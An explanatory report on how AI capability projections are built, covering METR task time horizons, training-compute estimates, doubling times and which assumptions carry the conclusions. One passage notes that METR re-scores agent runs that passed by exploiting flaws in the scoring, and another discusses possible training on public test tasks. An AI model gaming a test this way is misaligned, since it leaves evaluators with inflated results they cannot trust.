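# Separating observed trend data from projection assumptions in disputes over AI capabilities

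## What an AI capability projection is made of

An AI capability projection describes what AI systems will be able to do at some later date if certain trends continue. Governments and companies plan around such projections. Most projections start from a few well-known data series: the amount of computation used to train models, the models' scores on standard tests, and the length of the tasks they can finish. People who accept the same data still disagree, often widely, about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

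A typical projection is that, if current trends continue, by 2030 AI will complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a month. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes a more cautious projection of this form, about tasks that take several days. Such a projection is built from observed data, estimates calculated from those data, a curve drawn through the estimates, and assumptions that extend the curve past its last point.

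### From test runs to a date

Observed data are what someone recorded directly. For task length, most of the record comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. Its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, holds about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it use tools, attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail (METR, 2026). METR also pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take.

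An estimate is a quantity calculated from observed data using a model or a guess. The estimate in the example is the time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. For each AI model, METR fits an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as the human completion time rises, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended, and agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

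That interval is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. A test is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks give unreliable horizons above 16 hours. In November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

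One way around saturation is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score so that a new, harder test can take over when an old one stops being informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is also an estimate, and it assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not strictly true.

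A trend fit is a curve that an analyst chooses to summarise past data points. METR plots horizons against release dates and fits an exponential curve, on which horizons double over a fixed period called the doubling time. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months. The analyst must also decide which models to include before fitting the curve. Epoch AI normally includes only models that beat every earlier release. When it asked whether progress had sped up, it also tried three other rules, and its main conclusions held under all of them.

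Everything so far describes models that METR has already tested. To project to 2030, the analyst has to assume that the doubling time will stay the same and that success on METR's tasks carries over to month-long projects in a real company. Given those assumptions, the date when models can do such projects follows by arithmetic. If a month of work is 167 hours, going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. At seven months each, that is a little over two years, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. Starting from the low end of the confidence interval moves it to about January 2029, and the high end moves it to late 2026. Ho and colleagues mention signs that the doubling time fell to four months in 2024. At that pace, the date would be the spring of 2027.

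All of these dates fall before 2030, so the claim holds even if its starting point is off by a good deal. It fails if the doubling time stretches beyond about twelve months, and it fails at any doubling time if METR's tidy tasks are a poor guide to real projects. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the conclusion. Here, the steadiness of the trend and the realism of the tasks are load-bearing, but the exact horizon of Opus 4.6 is not.

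### Projection and forecast

Climate scientists have long had to distinguish between what would happen under certain assumptions and what will probably happen, and their terms also work for AI. In the glossary entry *Projection*, which Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services (NCCS) took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), projections differ from predictions in being "conditional on assumptions" that may or may not come true. Under the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A forecaster has already judged how likely the assumptions are and is accountable for whether the forecast proves right.

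In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made both a projection and a forecast of the longest time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a projection of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra thought the doubling time might have shortened recently, and so forecast 24 hours, with a one in five chance of a figure below about 15 and a one in five chance of a figure above about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and in early March Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. That criticism doesn't apply to the projection, which remains correct whatever the models do because it didn't include a claim that the old trend would continue.

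Authors do not always use "projection" and "forecast" this way. Ho and colleagues extend their index in a straight line to October 2028 and call the result a "naive forecast", while warning that the method ignores whatever drives the trend; by the IPCC's definition it is a projection. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* first projects that if developers keep scaling up, the computing clusters for training the leading models would cost over $100 billion by 2030. It then considers reasons growth might stop, including shortages of data, electricity and money, judges them mostly uncompelling, and concludes that scaling is likely to continue. That assessment of the obstacles turns the projection into a forecast, so it is the step most worth checking for a reader who doubts the conclusion.

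### The inputs behind the curve

The usual explanation for why a horizon doubles every seven months starts with what developers put in, including training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Other sources give slightly lower rates because they track different models. "Frontier model" can mean one of the most capable models at its release or one of the most compute-intensive, and those are not always the same.

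Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model works through an enormous quantity of text and other material, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce its prediction errors. Pretraining loss is the size of those errors. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model can compress text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and the model gets better at tasks like writing code or solving science problems. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this stage. Developers can also use compute after training, at inference, when someone uses the model and it works through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 a growing share of improvement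 has come from inference and from work done after pretraining.

Scaling laws relate compute to loss. In experiments, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly along a power law, so developers can predict a large model's loss from the results of small ones. Despite the name, these laws are trend fits like any other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a well-known 2020 version, which Kaplan co-wrote, underestimated the value of extra training data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the experiments, and a 2022 version corrected it. Scaling laws predict only loss, so getting from a lower loss to a longer time horizon takes a further assumption.

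The other input is algorithmic efficiency: how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year gives effective compute, and so

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency.

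Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, it trains a new model with four times as much compute, using methods that get three times as much out of each operation. The new model takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP but is as good as one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP using the old methods, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Three such years multiply effective compute by 1,728, with physical compute contributing a factor of 64 and efficiency a factor of 27. These numbers are illustrative but not far from published ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives growth of 4.5x a year for training compute and over 10x for effective compute from pretraining, or more than 30x when improvements made after pretraining are included.

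Physical compute is much the easier of the two factors to count. A developer knows which chips it ran and for how long, and Gundlach and colleagues describe compute growth as "relatively straightforward to measure". Outsiders lack the developer's logs, so their estimates can be wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

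Analysts infer algorithmic efficiency rather than recording it. They estimate how much of the rise in capability the extra compute would have produced with unchanged methods, and credit the remainder to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues use this method to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 6x a year. Their range is wide, from 1x to 50x, mostly because they cannot estimate precisely how much capability a given increase in compute produces. Replacing the 3x in the example with the ends of that range gives effective compute growth of 4x or 200x a year.

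The factors are also not independent, because some algorithms are much more useful at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical but realistic design that saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The identity holds by definition for any past year, but it doesn't justify setting compute growth to zero in a projection while keeping the 3x, because part of the 3x may have come from compute growth.

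### Data, curve or causes

Critics of the month-by-2030 sentence can have quite different complaints, and the complaints call for different evidence.

Some critics dispute the data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of METR's tasks are extremely unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, questions the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact although some rest on very few attempts and others on guesswork. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. On an exponential trend with a seven-month doubling time, a constant error of that size shifts the date at which a given horizon is reached by only about eight months. Unrealistic tasks are the more serious worry, because the gap between tests and real work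 may widen as projects get longer. More realistic tasks and more human timings would help settle both points.

Another critic may accept all the measured time horizons but fit a different curve to them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four curve shapes fit the existing data equally well but diverge afterwards. Settling this dispute will require waiting for new models, since improving the old measurements won't help much.

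The disagreement over causes is the easiest to miss, since the two sides may accept the same data and fit the same curve to it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take it as given that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and ask what happens to horizons if compute slows before 2030. The answer depends on what caused horizons to grow. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which implies that a halt in spending would slow progress severely. McCandlish holds that much of the recent gain came from algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research. Evidence about chip supply, company revenue and the productivity of AI research might help decide between these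 views, but another point on METR's chart would not.

### A line of degree

Even the bottom layer involves judgement. METR's reviewers look for runs in which an agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and re-score them. Where no human finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would have taken, and METR's analysis suggests that about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of four. Calculating the horizon also requires assuming a shape for the success curve, which can lower the estimate even when a model's record improves. In one check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to flatten out to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

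"Data" and "assumption" are the ends of a scale. A figure's place on it depends on how much the figure would change if another competent analyst made different defensible choices, and that place does not always match the order of the layers. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation, while the time horizons it is calculated from change far more, because an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one exception: if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the error would grow with task length, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

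## How training compute is estimated and which models are counted

Most of the points on charts of training compute are estimates rather than measurements. Few developers publish the total, so outside analysts work it out from whatever the developer has disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the largest public collection of such figures, a database of more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards, 38% of which have a training compute figure. The common statement that training compute grows "4x to 5x a year" comes from this database.

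### Two ways to reach a total

One method counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of text. A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

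Epoch AI's documentation uses Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, as its worked example. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the total is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

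The two results differ by about 9%, which is good agreement for calculations that share no inputs. The same record lists a utilisation of 41.92%, which is less certain than it looks. It appears to be a measurement, but it exactly equals 8.1 × 10^23, about halfway between the two estimates, divided by the computation the chips could have done at full speed.

Few developers disclose as much as Meta did. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% of the models it tracks, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and the utilisation for 2%. Analysts have to guess the missing values, and the errors multiply. Suppose the number of chips and the training time could each be off by a factor of 1.5, and utilisation by a factor of 1.3. If all three errors are in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 2.9. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is about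 1.9.

Modest changes to several inputs can together change a compute estimate severalfold, as guesses about Anthropic's models show. In a discussion thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series from 3 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token, and 120 training tokens for each of them. The revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. Neither input changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of four. An error in the parameter count affects the total twice, because Nesov, like many analysts, derives the number of tokens from it. The hardware method gives the same fourfold drop, because Nesov halved the assumed number of chips and switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at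 about half the speed on most chips.

Epoch AI labels its records by how far off their figures could be. A "Confident" record is accurate within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined these labels as 90% confidence intervals. A "Confident" figure of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers a range from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. On a trend that grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months and a factor of 30 just over two years.

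### Which models are in the trend

The figure of 4x to 5x a year comes from a 2024 report in which Epoch AI fitted growth rates to four overlapping groups: notable models, frontier models, top language models, and the top models within leading companies. All four rates fell in that range. Epoch AI recommends this range as a baseline for future growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Its later fits are similar, at 4.4x a year since 2010 for AI models generally and 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x for the latter.

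The similar growth rates across such different groups are reassuring, but small differences in rate compound. Over four more years, growth of 4x a year would multiply compute by 256, and 6x a year would multiply it by about 1,300.

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria, including more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results on a recognised benchmark, historical significance, and a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff can also add a model at their discretion. The cost threshold rises as the largest runs get more expensive, so some models that would once have qualified on cost now have to qualify another way. The citation criterion works against recent models, which have had less time to collect citations. Both effects influence the average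 notable model more than the largest ones.

Epoch AI's database documentation gives two definitions of "frontier" models. An overview page defines them as the top ten by training compute at release, while the guide to the records uses the top five. Both definitions rank models by compute rather than capability. The 5x figure uses the top five.

Ranking models by uncertain estimates of training compute also introduces a bias. Because an overestimate can move a model into the top five and an underestimate can move it out, the listed models are more likely than average to have overestimated compute.

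The database can't include a model that nobody has announced. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that the largest models at any time are probably public, but that assumption is less safe now. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that it had built three unreleased models since August. The August model had a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A data series dated by release lags behind what developers have trained. If the lag is constant, the growth rate doesn't change, but if it lengthens, growth looks slower than it is.

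Developers do not disclose the training compute of some publicly known models. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models and had compute estimates for 44. The other 26 may not be typical, because the companies with the largest training runs also have strong commercial reasons not to disclose details about them.

### What one model's total includes

Epoch AI defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, the further training that follows it. This in principle includes reinforcement learning, but the separate field for fine-tuning compute is filled in for only 7% of models. The factor of six also doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because the model first generates many attempts at a problem, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on some or all of them. To estimate this compute, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the developer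 generated. As developers put more compute into this stage, estimates based only on pretraining tokens will fall further short of the true total.

Several releases can also share one pretraining run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 by further training its V3 model. When Epoch AI projects how many models will pass a given compute threshold, it counts new training runs rather than products, so V3 and R1 count as one model.

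The definition covers only the compute that went into a given model, so it excludes experiments and discarded runs. It also excludes compute used to train other models in the same family. Pretraining the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million chip-hours, with just over half going into the 70-billion-parameter model and the rest into smaller models. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, the large model's compute does not appear in the small model's total. The series measures the size of individual training runs, and a developer may need far more compute than that to produce a good model.

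### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure as McCandlish, saying that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models include some that advanced the frontier of capability. Many used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, and the totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish. 机器之心 reports McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress.

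Anthropic is best placed to know these numbers, but it did not publish a figure for each model. "Most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the subject. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models face extra safety duties, and that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. This gives Anthropic a reason to publicise the fact but little reason to invent it, since the lower threshold would apply to its own models too.

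The disclosure matters because it suggests that the estimates err in one direction. Epoch AI's error ranges are symmetrical, and independent errors roughly balance out across many models, but errors with a common cause don't. If analysts judge a model's compute partly by how capable it is or how much it costs to use, they will overestimate the compute of every model from a developer that has learned to build equally capable models with less compute.

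How much this error changes the trend depends on when it arose. If every estimate since 2020 were three times too high, growth would still be 5x a year. But developers used to publish more about their models, so the early estimates are probably more accurate. If the estimates were accurate in 2020 and three times too high six years later, growth measured between those two points would fall from 5x to 4.2x a year, which is still within the published interval. If the whole error arose in the last two years, growth over those two years would be only 2.9x a year. The recent growth rate, which matters most to anyone extending the curve to 2030, is therefore much less certain than the long-run trend.

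It is also possible that the trend in the largest runs needs no correction. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's figures don't affect that estimate. In that case, the series is still a less reliable guide to capability, because some of the models that advanced the frontier were trained in much smaller runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

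Errors in compute estimates affect counts of models above a threshold more than they affect growth rates. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated to about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 FLOP actually used 8 × 10^25, correcting the estimate would barely change a trend line that spans several powers of ten, but it would remove the model from the count.

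Analysts who overstate the growth in compute will also understate the gains in algorithmic efficiency, which they calculate as the remainder.

### Four series that share a name

"Compute growth" can mean growth in the size of training runs, the supply of chips, the size of data centres or a company's spending. The rates below are the latest from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and its other 2026 publications.

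| Series | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run, top five language models at release | 5x (90% interval 4x to 6x) | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x (simulated range 2.3x to 5.1x) | Since August 2024 |
| A company's compute spending | 4x for Anthropic, 3x for OpenAI | Since 2023 for Anthropic |

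The measured growth rate of chip sales depends heavily on the start date. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly 6x in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, and about 2.5x a year since. So a chart shows a sharp slowdown if it starts in 2023 and fairly steady growth if it starts in 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

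The data centre figure is based on only ten data points, and several of them are expansions of a site that had already held the record. Epoch AI estimates each site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. For most sites, it then converts power into computing capacity using the energy efficiency of the owner's usual chips. It ran 1,000 simulations with random errors in the capacities and dates, which produced the range of 2.3x to 5.1x. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no much larger site until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend, so the record could stay the same for a year without the trend having ended.

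Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips if developers run training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power behind frontier runs was growing about 2.4x a year, close to the 2.3x growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Total compute per run grew faster, partly because runs were getting longer.

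A company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their computing power grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years, so gaps between these series can last for a while but not indefinitely.

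Computing power grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more computing over time. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a company that spends four times as much on new chips as it did a year earlier gets about six times the computing power. The 2.5x growth in chip sales implies that the world's spending on chips grew about 1.7x a year.

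The size of a company's training runs cannot be inferred from its total spending. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could in principle finish in two days, takes about 70 million H100-hours with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or about 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Most of Anthropic's money must therefore go on other things, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and its spending could quadruple again without any increase in the size of its largest run.

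## How task time horizons are measured and which results are robust

METR runs its own tests, so its time horizons are based on firmer data than outsiders' estimates of training compute. A claim like "horizons double every four months" also depends on two statistical fits, one for each model's success curve and one for the trend line through the horizons. Several analysts have repeated these fits with different choices, and some of METR's results changed far more than others.

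### From passes and failures to a doubling time

Thomas Kwa and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The current version of their test set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 very short ones known as SWAA. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours. Every task has written instructions and a clear test of success, and none requires knowledge of an existing codebase.

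METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of tasks, METR has no usable human times, so it relies on an expert's estimate. The people it hires have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without already knowing the project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone familiar with the project would be quicker.

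METR then runs each AI model on the tasks, usually six or eight times per task. Among tasks near the length of its 50% horizon, a model typically completes some every time, fails others every time, and has mixed results on the rest. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Extra runs on the same tasks therefore add little information. Extra tasks would add much more, but METR has to design them and pay people to do them.

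For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Because some tasks are closely related, METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

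The curve depends on the ratio of t to h, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. A commenter on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) argued that this logarithmic scale matters more than the choice of an S-shaped curve.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Setting the chance to 80% makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

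A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, and about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6, which makes the exponent 1.67. So two models with identical 50% horizons can differ by a factor of 2.5 at 80% because of the slope alone. At 99%, the formula gives about 7 minutes for the steeper curve and 20 seconds for the shallower one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them broken.

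The last step regresses the logarithm of each leading model's horizon on its release date, and the inverse of the slope gives the doubling time. Release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the result. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise much else about the chart, describe the growth as "entirely empirical" and do not challenge it.

### Seven months, four months or 3.6

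On the original test set, time horizons doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a possible speed-up in 2024. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026 with more long tasks and fewer flawed ones, gave a doubling time of about four months for recent models. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks and gives 3.6 months. At these rates, horizons would grow 3.3x, 8x and 10x a year, or about 116x, 4,100x and 10,300x over four years.

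The choice of starting date, rather than the new tasks, explains most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used the original test set and put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 4.4 months, close to what METR later got with the larger set.

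Suppose time horizons doubled every seven months for five years and then every four months for two years. They would have doubled 8.6 times in the first period and six times in the second, or once every 5.8 months on average. An analyst who started the trend line at the beginning of the sixth year would get a doubling time of four months from the same data.

Starting the trend fit at a later date keeps slower years out of an estimate of the current rate, but it also leaves few models to estimate it from. The original hint of a speed-up in 2024 came from only six data points, though later models have supported it. Kwa estimates that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, or one doubling every three and a half months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that quite different curves fit the horizons equally well, so the horizons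 alone cannot show whether the faster rate is a lasting change or a temporary burst.

The doubling time also depends on holding the success rate fixed. Because people fail at long tasks too, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The difference is large because the new horizon is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement moves that point a long way. A model that beat people at every task length would have no crossing. The 1.9-month figure is a fair basis for estimating when AI becomes more reliable than people, but it can't be used to project 50% horizons.

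### How far the levels move

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) is the most thorough check of the horizons themselves. It first reports an error in METR's fitting program, which until March 2026 penalized steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tested other reasonable modelling choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon at the time. The table also includes one result from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

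| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other shapes of success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for noise in human times | 36% lower for Opus 4.6, to 7 h 38 min |
| Noise correction and private tasks only | About 55% lower for Opus 4.6, to 5 h 20 min |
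| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher |

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a developer could train on them, deliberately or not. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. Opus 4.6's horizon drops much more, almost entirely because of four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed each of them half the time or less, while Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the fourth in 86% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. The four tasks involve optimising code or models, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar problems elsewhere. Cheating therefore seems unlikely, but the 12-hour figure still depends heavily on these four tasks out of 228, which account for nearly five hours of it.

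Noise in the human times can inflate the measured horizon. If METR's few testers happen to be slow on a task, it ends up among the long ones, so the longest tasks are more likely than average to have exaggerated times. A model that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added random error to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship back to zero error. The resulting estimate is an extrapolation, and Barry couldn't rule out that the true correction would lower the horizon by anywhere from nothing to 60%.

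ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also includes a correction in the opposite direction, which raises the horizons by counting failed human attempts. METR discards these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, and Kwa concedes that counting such attempts would increase the measured task lengths. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would also raise the average human time, by about 25%, while timing top engineers instead of the professionals METR hired would lower it.

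Most of these alternatives fall within the published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours), though the combined correction in the table barely does. The interval is so wide that falling within it offers limited reassurance. Barry considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, and it often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

The 80% horizons are less robust and a poor basis for projection, because competent analysts disagree even about whether the published figures are too low or too high. Barry's alternative curves and noise correction generally raise the horizons, sometimes to double the published figure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published figures are already about ten times too high, because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and hard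 tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

### Running out of long tasks

All of these problems are worst for the leading models, because the test set has few tasks that are too hard for them. According to Cotra, only 19 tasks take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. There is therefore very little data to constrain its success curve for long tasks, and the point where the curve crosses 50% depends partly on results on easy tasks.

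By June 2026, even 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to find an upper limit to the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*). The model completed some tasks that no public model tested by METR had managed before. METR judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. But a test that finds no upper limit is also consistent with progress well above the trend, so this result is weaker evidence about the trend than an ordinary data point.

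The longer tasks in the November update were meant to restore some of the suite's ability to measure the most capable models. They are expensive to make, and they again make the human completion times less reliable, because few people will spend a week on a timed test and METR must rely more on estimates.

### Which errors reach the rate

Much of the uncertainty about the length of the horizons has little effect on the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertain human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, but the doubling time held steady. One reason is that the horizons cover such a wide range. Kwa remarks that it makes little difference whether GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Reaching Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours takes 16.4 doublings from half a second and 13.8 from three seconds. Over the seven years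 between the two models, the average doubling time is therefore 5.1 or 6.1 months, so a sixfold error at one end of the series changes it by about a month.

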